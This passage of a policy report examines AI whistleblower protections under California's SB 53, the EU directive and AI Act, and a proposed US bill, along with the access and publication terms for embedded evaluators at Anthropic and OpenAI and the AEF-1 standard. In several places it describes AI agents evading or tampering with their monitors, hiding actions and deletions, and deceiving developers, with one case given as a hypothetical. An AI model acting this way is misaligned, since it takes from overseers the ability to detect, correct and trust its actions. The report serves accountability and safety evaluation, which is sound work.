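But rules of this kind work only if staff know what they are. Suppose OpenAI had proof that one of the researchers had sent Greenblatt a secret design, and the dismissal was justified. Colleagues who hadn't seen the proof would know only that people who talked to METR had lost their jobs. They couldn't tell whether the offence was using Signal, deleting messages, discussing model design or talking to outsiders too often. A cautious employee would avoid all four, even if OpenAI had objected to only one.

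A modest amount of fear among employees could keep a lot of information from an evaluator. Suppose three employees know about a problem, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, independently of the others. The evaluator will hear about it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If fear reduces each employee's chance to 20%, that falls to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Real colleagues influence one another, so they may all stay silent together, which would reduce the evaluator's chance of hearing about the problem even further.

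The evidence that this has happened at OpenAI comes mostly from the three researchers. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening. The three have an interest in saying this, but their prediction is plausible, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it to a reporter. The letter also asked OpenAI to state how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would reduce the uncertainty even if OpenAI never explained the dismissals.

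### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws usually cover reports of lawbreaking, so employees who warned about AI before 2026 often had little legal protection. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in a 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

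California tried to fill part of this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives the strongest protections to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

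A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things, the first being that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This is hard to show because a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

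The other is that the developer has violated SB 53 itself, which will often be easier to show. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, apart from reasonable statements made in good faith. So if a supervisor removed an adverse finding about such a risk and the company then published a misleading summary, an employee who reported it could be protected. The same would apply if a company promised outside evaluations in its framework and did not carry them out.

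The permitted recipients are the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer can't use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, or retaliate against someone for making them. SB 53 also set up a system that any member of the public can use to report safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But that office is not on the list of recipients, so an employee who wants SB 53's protection would be safer going to the attorney general.

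Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send the employee monthly updates and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. Luskin's otherwise critical article, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), calls the recognition of a secure channel a step forward. The quarterly summaries can bring an unwelcome report to the board even if a manager would rather suppress it. Anonymity offers less protection when only two or three people know the fact being reported. If Korbak had complained anonymously about METR's access, for example, his managers could probably have guessed who wrote the complaint.

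An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for temporary relief, and recover attorney's fees if the suit succeeds. The employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

That rule could matter in a case like Korbak's. He was probably a covered employee, but METR is not a permitted recipient, so SB 53 would not protect his messages to the investigators. His warnings to his superiors are a better basis for a claim. He would have to show that they concerned a specific catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and a general worry about losing the ability to monitor models might not be enough. If he also showed that the warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence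 of mishandling that it has so far kept private.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects a wider range of employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or a superior. The violation need not involve a catastrophe, but the law has an exception for trade secrets, and a developer could argue that many details of an unreleased model qualify.

### The EU directive and the AI Act

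The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) covers far more people. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, shareholders, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as long as they learned about the breach through their work. Former workers also qualify. People can report a breach at another organisation they deal with at work, so an evaluator's employee can report a developer.

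Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to violations of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for systemic risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. Someone could therefore report that a developer had concealed such an incident from the authorities, even if this turned out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true when they reported it.

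The directive lets people report internally or go straight to a competent authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. They must keep the reporter's identity confidential, but each member state decides whether they have to accept anonymous reports. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has its own tool for anonymous reports.

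A person can also go public, but only under certain conditions. One is that an authority received a report and did not take appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. Another is that the person reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Fear of retaliation by the employer, or of an authority colluding with the employer, can also justify skipping the earlier steps.

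If the person suffers a detriment after reporting, courts presume it was retaliation unless whoever imposed it proves otherwise. Remedies include interim relief and full compensation. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't make someone liable for a disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. The directive also protects organisations connected with the reporter through work. If a METR employee reported a developer and the developer cancelled METR's contract in response, METR might have a claim. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had retaliated by not inviting METR to test its next model.

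These rights would probably not have helped the three OpenAI researchers if they worked in California. Member states put the directive into effect through their own employment and civil laws, which don't normally govern a dismissal in San Francisco. Even in Europe, talking to METR would not usually count as a protected report, because METR is not a public authority and a private conversation is not a public disclosure. A developer could change this by appointing an evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. Employees who told the evaluator about a suspected breach would then be reporting internally.

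### The proposed US law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the United States, whether or not they work on safety. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to the committee responsible for labour.

The U.S. Senate bill would protect reports on a broader range of subjects than California's law does. It covers AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not involve a broken law or the possible death of 50 people, so the bill would help address the complaint in the 2024 letter. A researcher would still have to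 identify a particular danger, and the company could dispute what response was appropriate.

Under the bill, covered people could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or act. The bill does not list journalists, outside researchers or evaluators as recipients. It would protect someone who assisted an official investigation, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a private arrangement with OpenAI.

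Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the person could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into arbitration first. The bill borrows its rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Under that law, as under SB 53, the employer must provide strong evidence in its defense once a protected report is shown to have contributed to the retaliation.

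The bill would be less useful to an evaluator's staff. It defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, so it would bar METR from punishing its staff, but OpenAI doesn't pay them. If OpenAI banned a METR researcher from its offices after the researcher reported a concern to Congress, the researcher would have to argue that OpenAI had "indirectly" harmed the terms of their job at METR. It's unclear whether a court would accept that. The bill also protects internal reports made to a person's own employer, so a METR researcher who took a concern to OpenAI's safety team would not clearly be protected.

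The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, days before the dismissals, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so if it lapses, they could well reintroduce it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the current proposals before passing them.

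### Three people under three laws

The table compares three people who might learn of an adverse finding. It assumes that each works where the law in question applies.

| | SB 53 (in force) | EU directive and AI Act (in force) | US bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee who liaises with an evaluator | yes, if the job includes managing safety-incident risks | yes | yes |
| Contracted tester | no, unless legally an employee | yes | yes |
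| Evaluator's own employee | no | yes, and the evaluator may be too | yes against the evaluator, doubtful against the developer |
| Protected subjects | specific catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | violations of federal law; poor response to a specific danger; security lapses |
| Permitted recipients | state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | internal channel, authorities, sometimes the public | regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, some colleagues |
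| Where a non-disclosure agreement still binds | talking to evaluators, the press or the public; most reports by people outside the act | talking to evaluators in most cases; the press unless the conditions are met; details not needed to reveal a breach | talking to evaluators, the press or the public |

The employee who liaises with an evaluator has some protection under all three, but mainly for reports to someone other than the evaluator. SB 53 would have protected Korbak if he had reported a suspected violation to the attorney general, but not if he had given the same information to METR without permission, even though METR was better equipped to understand it. A legislature could add evaluators to the list of recipients. Companies would reasonably object if that let staff send trade secrets to any group that called itself an evaluator, so the law would need to define which organisations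 qualify and how they must protect what they receive.

Contracted testers have the weakest legal position in California. SB 53 doesn't protect most contractors, even though developers use them to look for the dangers the law covers. A separate federal law protects testers from trade-secret liability if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't require the developer to hire them again.

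Employees of an evaluation organisation can usually count on its support, because it wants the findings too. The organisation itself is at risk, because it may lose access to the models it tests. Of the three laws, only the EU directive directly addresses that risk.

Neither the two laws nor the US bill would do much to protect the invented contractor whose supervisor dropped the six runs in which an agent hid a deletion. SB 53 doesn't cover most contractors. The EU directive does, but dropping six runs from an internal report may not break the AI Act. The US bill would also cover the contractor, but a 3% rate of concealed deletions in an office task probably doesn't count as a substantial and specific danger. Most adverse findings are this ordinary, but they may become important later, when a more capable model does the same thing with access to something more valuable than an office file.

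For such findings, testers need protection in their contracts and in the developer's own rules. A developer could state in writing which subjects staff and testers may discuss with a named evaluator, which channels they should use, and that it won't punish anyone who follows those rules. Anthropic has done part of this by telling employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees who know which subjects are off limits can speak more freely about the rest.

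## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigators had to ask OpenAI for every batch of transcripts, and they learned how much was missing only by testing the batches they got. Embedded evaluators should have less trouble, because with a company laptop and a desk near the people who run the training, they could search the records themselves and ask a colleague what a strange entry meant. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders such access. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, but the agreements differed greatly in how much access and freedom to publish they gave evaluators.

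### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down while safety measures caught up. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

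These phrases left a lot unspecified. Employees of an AI company don't all have the same access; a recruiter, for example, can't normally open the training code. And a developer that gives up all control over an evaluator's conclusions can still remove the evidence for them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not fill the gaps. Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document in late September. Independent outside evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the signatories didn't specify how the reviews should work or what would make an evaluator independent. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company could arguably honour it by hiring a consultant to write a private report, which would fall far short of what Amodei and Altman had promised. This difference mattered in November, when OpenAI announced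 its agreements with evaluators and, as thezvi points out, presented them as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

### The October negotiations

On 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take company secrets to competitors. One of the two people described two safeguards under discussion: company employees would observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

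The fear is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers could steal much more from an embedded team.

But both safeguards have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake while another employee is listening. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had already worked under escort in that summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster, they had access to internal code and some technical staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report on these problems, and the public got a broad summary.

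A ban on working at rivals would be especially restrictive if it applied to whole organisations, because few organisations can do this work. METR signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, so the companies evidently did not insist on a ban on whole organisations. They may still have barred individual researchers from working at both companies.

A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a competitor would like to know how a developer trained its model to reason, and an evaluator needs the same information to decide whether training taught the model to hide its intentions. In such a case, no definition of "confidential" can fully satisfy both the developer and the evaluator.

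Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and the two sides built a relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

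Anthropic's reply is compatible with what the sources said, because one of them reported that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. OpenAI's denial is harder to assess. Reuters saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a developer with such a contract could control most of a report without approving its full text. As recently as June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

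Anthropic's right to approve newcomers' reports also has a drawback. It lets Anthropic stop an accurate report, and it applies when the evaluator most needs to make a good impression. A new evaluator may well misread an unfamiliar system, but a right to comment is enough to correct mistakes.

### Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's tasks include attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators could watch models in training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. It also wanted them to verify that the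 company was keeping its safety commitments.

Accenture has a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could lose business if a harsh report made companies reluctant to use Anthropic's models. Evaluators objected to such commercial ties in an open letter that autumn. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR can afford to fund its own work because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

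Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Little is publicly known about what Faculty has done so far or what it is allowed to report. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic said the details of access and reporting were still being worked out. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, the terms it described to Reuters would let it approve Faculty's reports before publication.

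### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of its own risk-assessment teams. This gave the term "employee-level access" a much more precise meaning, because METR could compare its access with that of a particular group of employees. Except on a few excluded subjects, staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

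Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. The top level adds access like an employee's, and only METR has it. Anthropic said it was also working with Accenture, which it had called its first embedded evaluator a few weeks earlier, but Accenture did not yet have top-level access.

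The level matters a great deal when a finding is adverse. SecureBio's ban on redacting unfavourable results gives it little protection at the lowest level, because a developer that can withhold approval doesn't need to redact anything. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may then describe the cuts publicly, without revealing what they contained, and can go further than an ordinary redaction statement by saying whether it thinks they were justified.

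Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access, but bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

### Anthropic's redactions in November

On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had worked with the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but called that number very uncertain.

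Anthropic's published documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's corresponding estimate was 1.9, because its deep access let it include models that Anthropic had not released. METR also saw informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, since employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

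Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had seen no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of those limits had changed several times during the work, and it had no confidence in this conclusion. An outside expert might have been able to judge whether METR was right to hesitate, but only by reading the redacted analysis.

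Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was describing. This is one of the better reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic also let METR publish a headline that was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

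McCandlish added that this project began well before the embedding pledge and was separate from it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report, while the October terms for METR's embedded team allow cuts only in predefined categories. An explanation of why research is speeding up doesn't clearly fit categories such as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. But when Anthropic announced those terms, it also said that information about computing power and training could be too sensitive to publish. It is therefore unclear whether the embedded team could have published the evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

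### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce studies and tests the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire does interpretability research, the study of a model's internal computations. OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

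The table shows what OpenAI and the evaluators have disclosed about each engagement. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do models' internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI fix the problems? |
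| Duration | four months, six people | unspecified; limited to one training run | six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | unspecified |
| Access | selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training changes, monitoring systems | checkpoints, records of training and test attempts, monitoring records for that run | selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | "deep access" to internal models and systems |
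| Interviewees | staff approved by OpenAI; others only once OpenAI is involved | none listed for this engagement | researchers approved by OpenAI | unspecified |
| Publication and redaction | two reports; OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, including evidence | findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI | findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

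All four are called "assessors", but what they do differs a lot. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but people outside OpenAI shouldn't expect it to serve as an inspection.

Transluce's job is closer to an audit, because it will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. But it can't publish results about internal-only models. Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests for deception works on a public model but fails on a more capable unreleased one. It could report the success, but apparently not the failure. If OpenAI never released the second model, the public might never hear of the problem, even though OpenAI's staff could be using it every day.

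Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also has the right to approve each member of the research teams. A developer needs some check on who enters its offices, since an applicant might work for a competitor or a foreign government. But the same power would let the developer exclude a researcher who had embarrassed it, and the evaluator might find it hard to tell whether security was the real reason.

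### One adverse finding under Apollo's rules

Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four. It will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

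OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

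In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that an AI agent working inside the company changed the settings of the software that monitored it, and that her team filed the event as a bug. If she is right and the agent did it deliberately, the claim about internal use is false. What the public learns depends on what happens after she tells Apollo.

| What happens | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
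|---|---|---|
| Apollo finds the event in the logs | an agent tampered with its monitoring, and Apollo confirmed it | possibly the log entries and how the monitoring works, if OpenAI redacts them |
| Apollo can't get the logs, but OpenAI attests to the event | the event took place, according to OpenAI | whether the logs support OpenAI's account of it |
| Apollo can't get the logs, and OpenAI declines to attest | OpenAI would not confirm something that matters to the claim about internal use | what the engineer said |
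| The engineer isn't on the approved list and doesn't want OpenAI involved | nothing | that anybody tried to report a problem |

The first outcome is best for readers. OpenAI might still argue that the log entries are confidential, and if they are, the rule against cutting unfavourable findings wouldn't keep them in the report. Apollo would then have to state its conclusion without its best evidence, much as METR did in its November report on Anthropic. An expert who suspected an ordinary software fault would have no log entries to check.

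OpenAI may also have a good reason not to provide the logs, since it can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. An attestation is useful here because employees can misremember or know only part of what happened, and a company that has to answer formally has a reason to investigate. OpenAI also had a practical reason to be careful about informal remarks, because California sued it in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

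A refusal is much harder to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because it couldn't establish what happened, or because she was right and it didn't want to admit it. Apollo may know which explanation is most likely but be unable to publish the details that persuaded it. Readers should then treat the claim about internal use as unproven, which is still better than believing that Apollo checked and found no problem.

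Apollo's terms allow it to report refusals. Readers would benefit more if it always reported them and gave the total. If Apollo asked for ten attestations and received seven, readers who knew both numbers could assume the worst about the other three. If Apollo mentioned only the refusals it thought important, readers would have to trust its choice, even though Apollo may hope OpenAI will invite it back for another phase.

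The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the finding leaves no record. If employees who aren't on the approved list contact the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees who are willing to be identified can still speak to Apollo if OpenAI agrees, but those who fear the company's reaction will probably stay silent, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

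### METR's proposal and what OpenAI accepted

METR had published its own account of what outsiders should investigate. It divides the risk of losing control of AI into three subjects and makes a proposal for each. The alignment proposal covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misbehaviour. The control proposal covers whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. The third covers how much AI is speeding up the developer's research, the subject of the November report on Anthropic.

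OpenAI accepted a limited version of METR's alignment proposal. METR will study one reinforcement learning run, the largest OpenAI has conducted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the original proposal, which it described as a broad survey of misalignment. The two organizations have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

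Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities, search the records, and design experiments to bring out bad behaviour. This matters because rare misbehaviour is hard to find by reading random samples. If a model misbehaves in one attempt in 10,000, METR would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. A search for suspicious actions, or an experiment that makes them more likely, could find one much sooner.

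The engagement also lets METR compare checkpoints from different stages of a training run, which may show when an unwanted behaviour began. In August, OpenAI did not let the Hugging Face investigators examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training. OpenAI doesn't appear to have chosen this run to avoid trouble, since it is the company's largest and one of the most important to examine.

METR will still miss a lot if it sees only one run. Suppose OpenAI noticed deception in an earlier model and changed its training until its tests no longer detected any. The change might have made the model honest, or it might have taught the model to deceive people in ways the tests didn't catch. METR would want to compare runs from before and after the change, and to know what OpenAI's staff saw and why they responded as they did. Both are part of METR's broader proposal.

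The agreed access at OpenAI is also narrower. METR wrote in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. METR's researchers at Anthropic have close to that level of access. For the first phase at OpenAI, METR gets checkpoints and records from the selected run, within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" that OpenAI has not specified.

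### Is this employee-level access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly welcome the four projects but say the company promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", which is difficult if the company has chosen whom evaluators may ask.

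The dismissed researchers agree. Tomek Korbak wrote that auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access in his last week at the company, and asking colleagues why those conversations were necessary when Altman had publicly promised employee-like access. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, but their objection is based on published terms that anyone can compare with the pledge.

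thezvi raises what may be the most important gap. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers a main purpose of embedded evaluators. Apollo could find that a monitor works well, for example, without asking whether staff responded when it raised an alarm. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack shows why that matters, because a monitoring tool had alerted its staff two weeks before the attack peaked.

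In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that useful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It said some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Less than seven weeks later, it accepted narrower access, with an approved list of interviewees and limits on what it could see.

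But Apollo's principles also support part of OpenAI's approach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. The four claims in its OpenAI project follow that design. With a defined question, six people may learn more in four months than they would if they could open any document but didn't know where to start. A defined question also makes it easier to see whether the evaluators answered it, and Apollo has said its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

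OpenAI says the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It says it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learns. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, according to OpenAI, which says it also has a process for turning informal remarks into official statements. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said the evaluators would have deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI developed the protocols with input from the evaluators, and no law required it to admit them.

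Starting small is sensible when a company admits evaluators it hardly knows. Transluce's arrangement is a reasonable example, with six weeks of work followed by a longer assessment and broader access if both sides still want it. The case for starting small is weaker for METR, which has tested OpenAI's models since 2023 and had a researcher studying OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. Anthropic had also worked with METR for years, and it gave METR access close to an employee's within five weeks of Amodei's pledge. That makes it hard to argue that the lack of industry standards was the obstacle, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI could safely have done the same with all four organisations at once.

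## AEF-1, a written standard for independent evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separately with each evaluator they admitted, so the terms varied widely. A written standard gives evaluators minimum terms they can all insist on and lets readers compare reports. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, has written one, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

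Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the event page for the Forum's public launch in San Diego, announced the release of a new standard. Transluce and METR are both members, and the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules they follow. They know from experience how a developer can spoil a test, but they have an interest in being stricter with developers than with themselves.

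### What AEF-1 requires and what evaluators need only disclose

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, including a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises several of its conditions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 sets the main condition on independence: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer, so a developer's subsidiary could not meet this condition.

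Section 2.4, by contrast, requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator can therefore have a conflict and still comply, as long as readers know about it. The checklist includes questions such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Going by the section's wording, an evaluator who answered "yes" would not have broken the rule, because the answer is itself a disclosure. Section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding in them.

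The standard's guidance on time is flexible too. SecureBio had four business days to test Astra instead of the suggested 20, so it recorded the shortfall in its AEF-1 disclosure and reported its results. Many evaluators would have to do the same. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that developers often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

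There is a practical case for requiring disclosure and leaving the judgement to readers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. If AEF-1 barred everyone with a past tie, there might be too few testers left. But disclosure doesn't make a tester less biased, and it helps readers only if the disclosure questions cover the ties that matter.

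### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on the terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

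1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them. No payment or other reward should depend on what they find.
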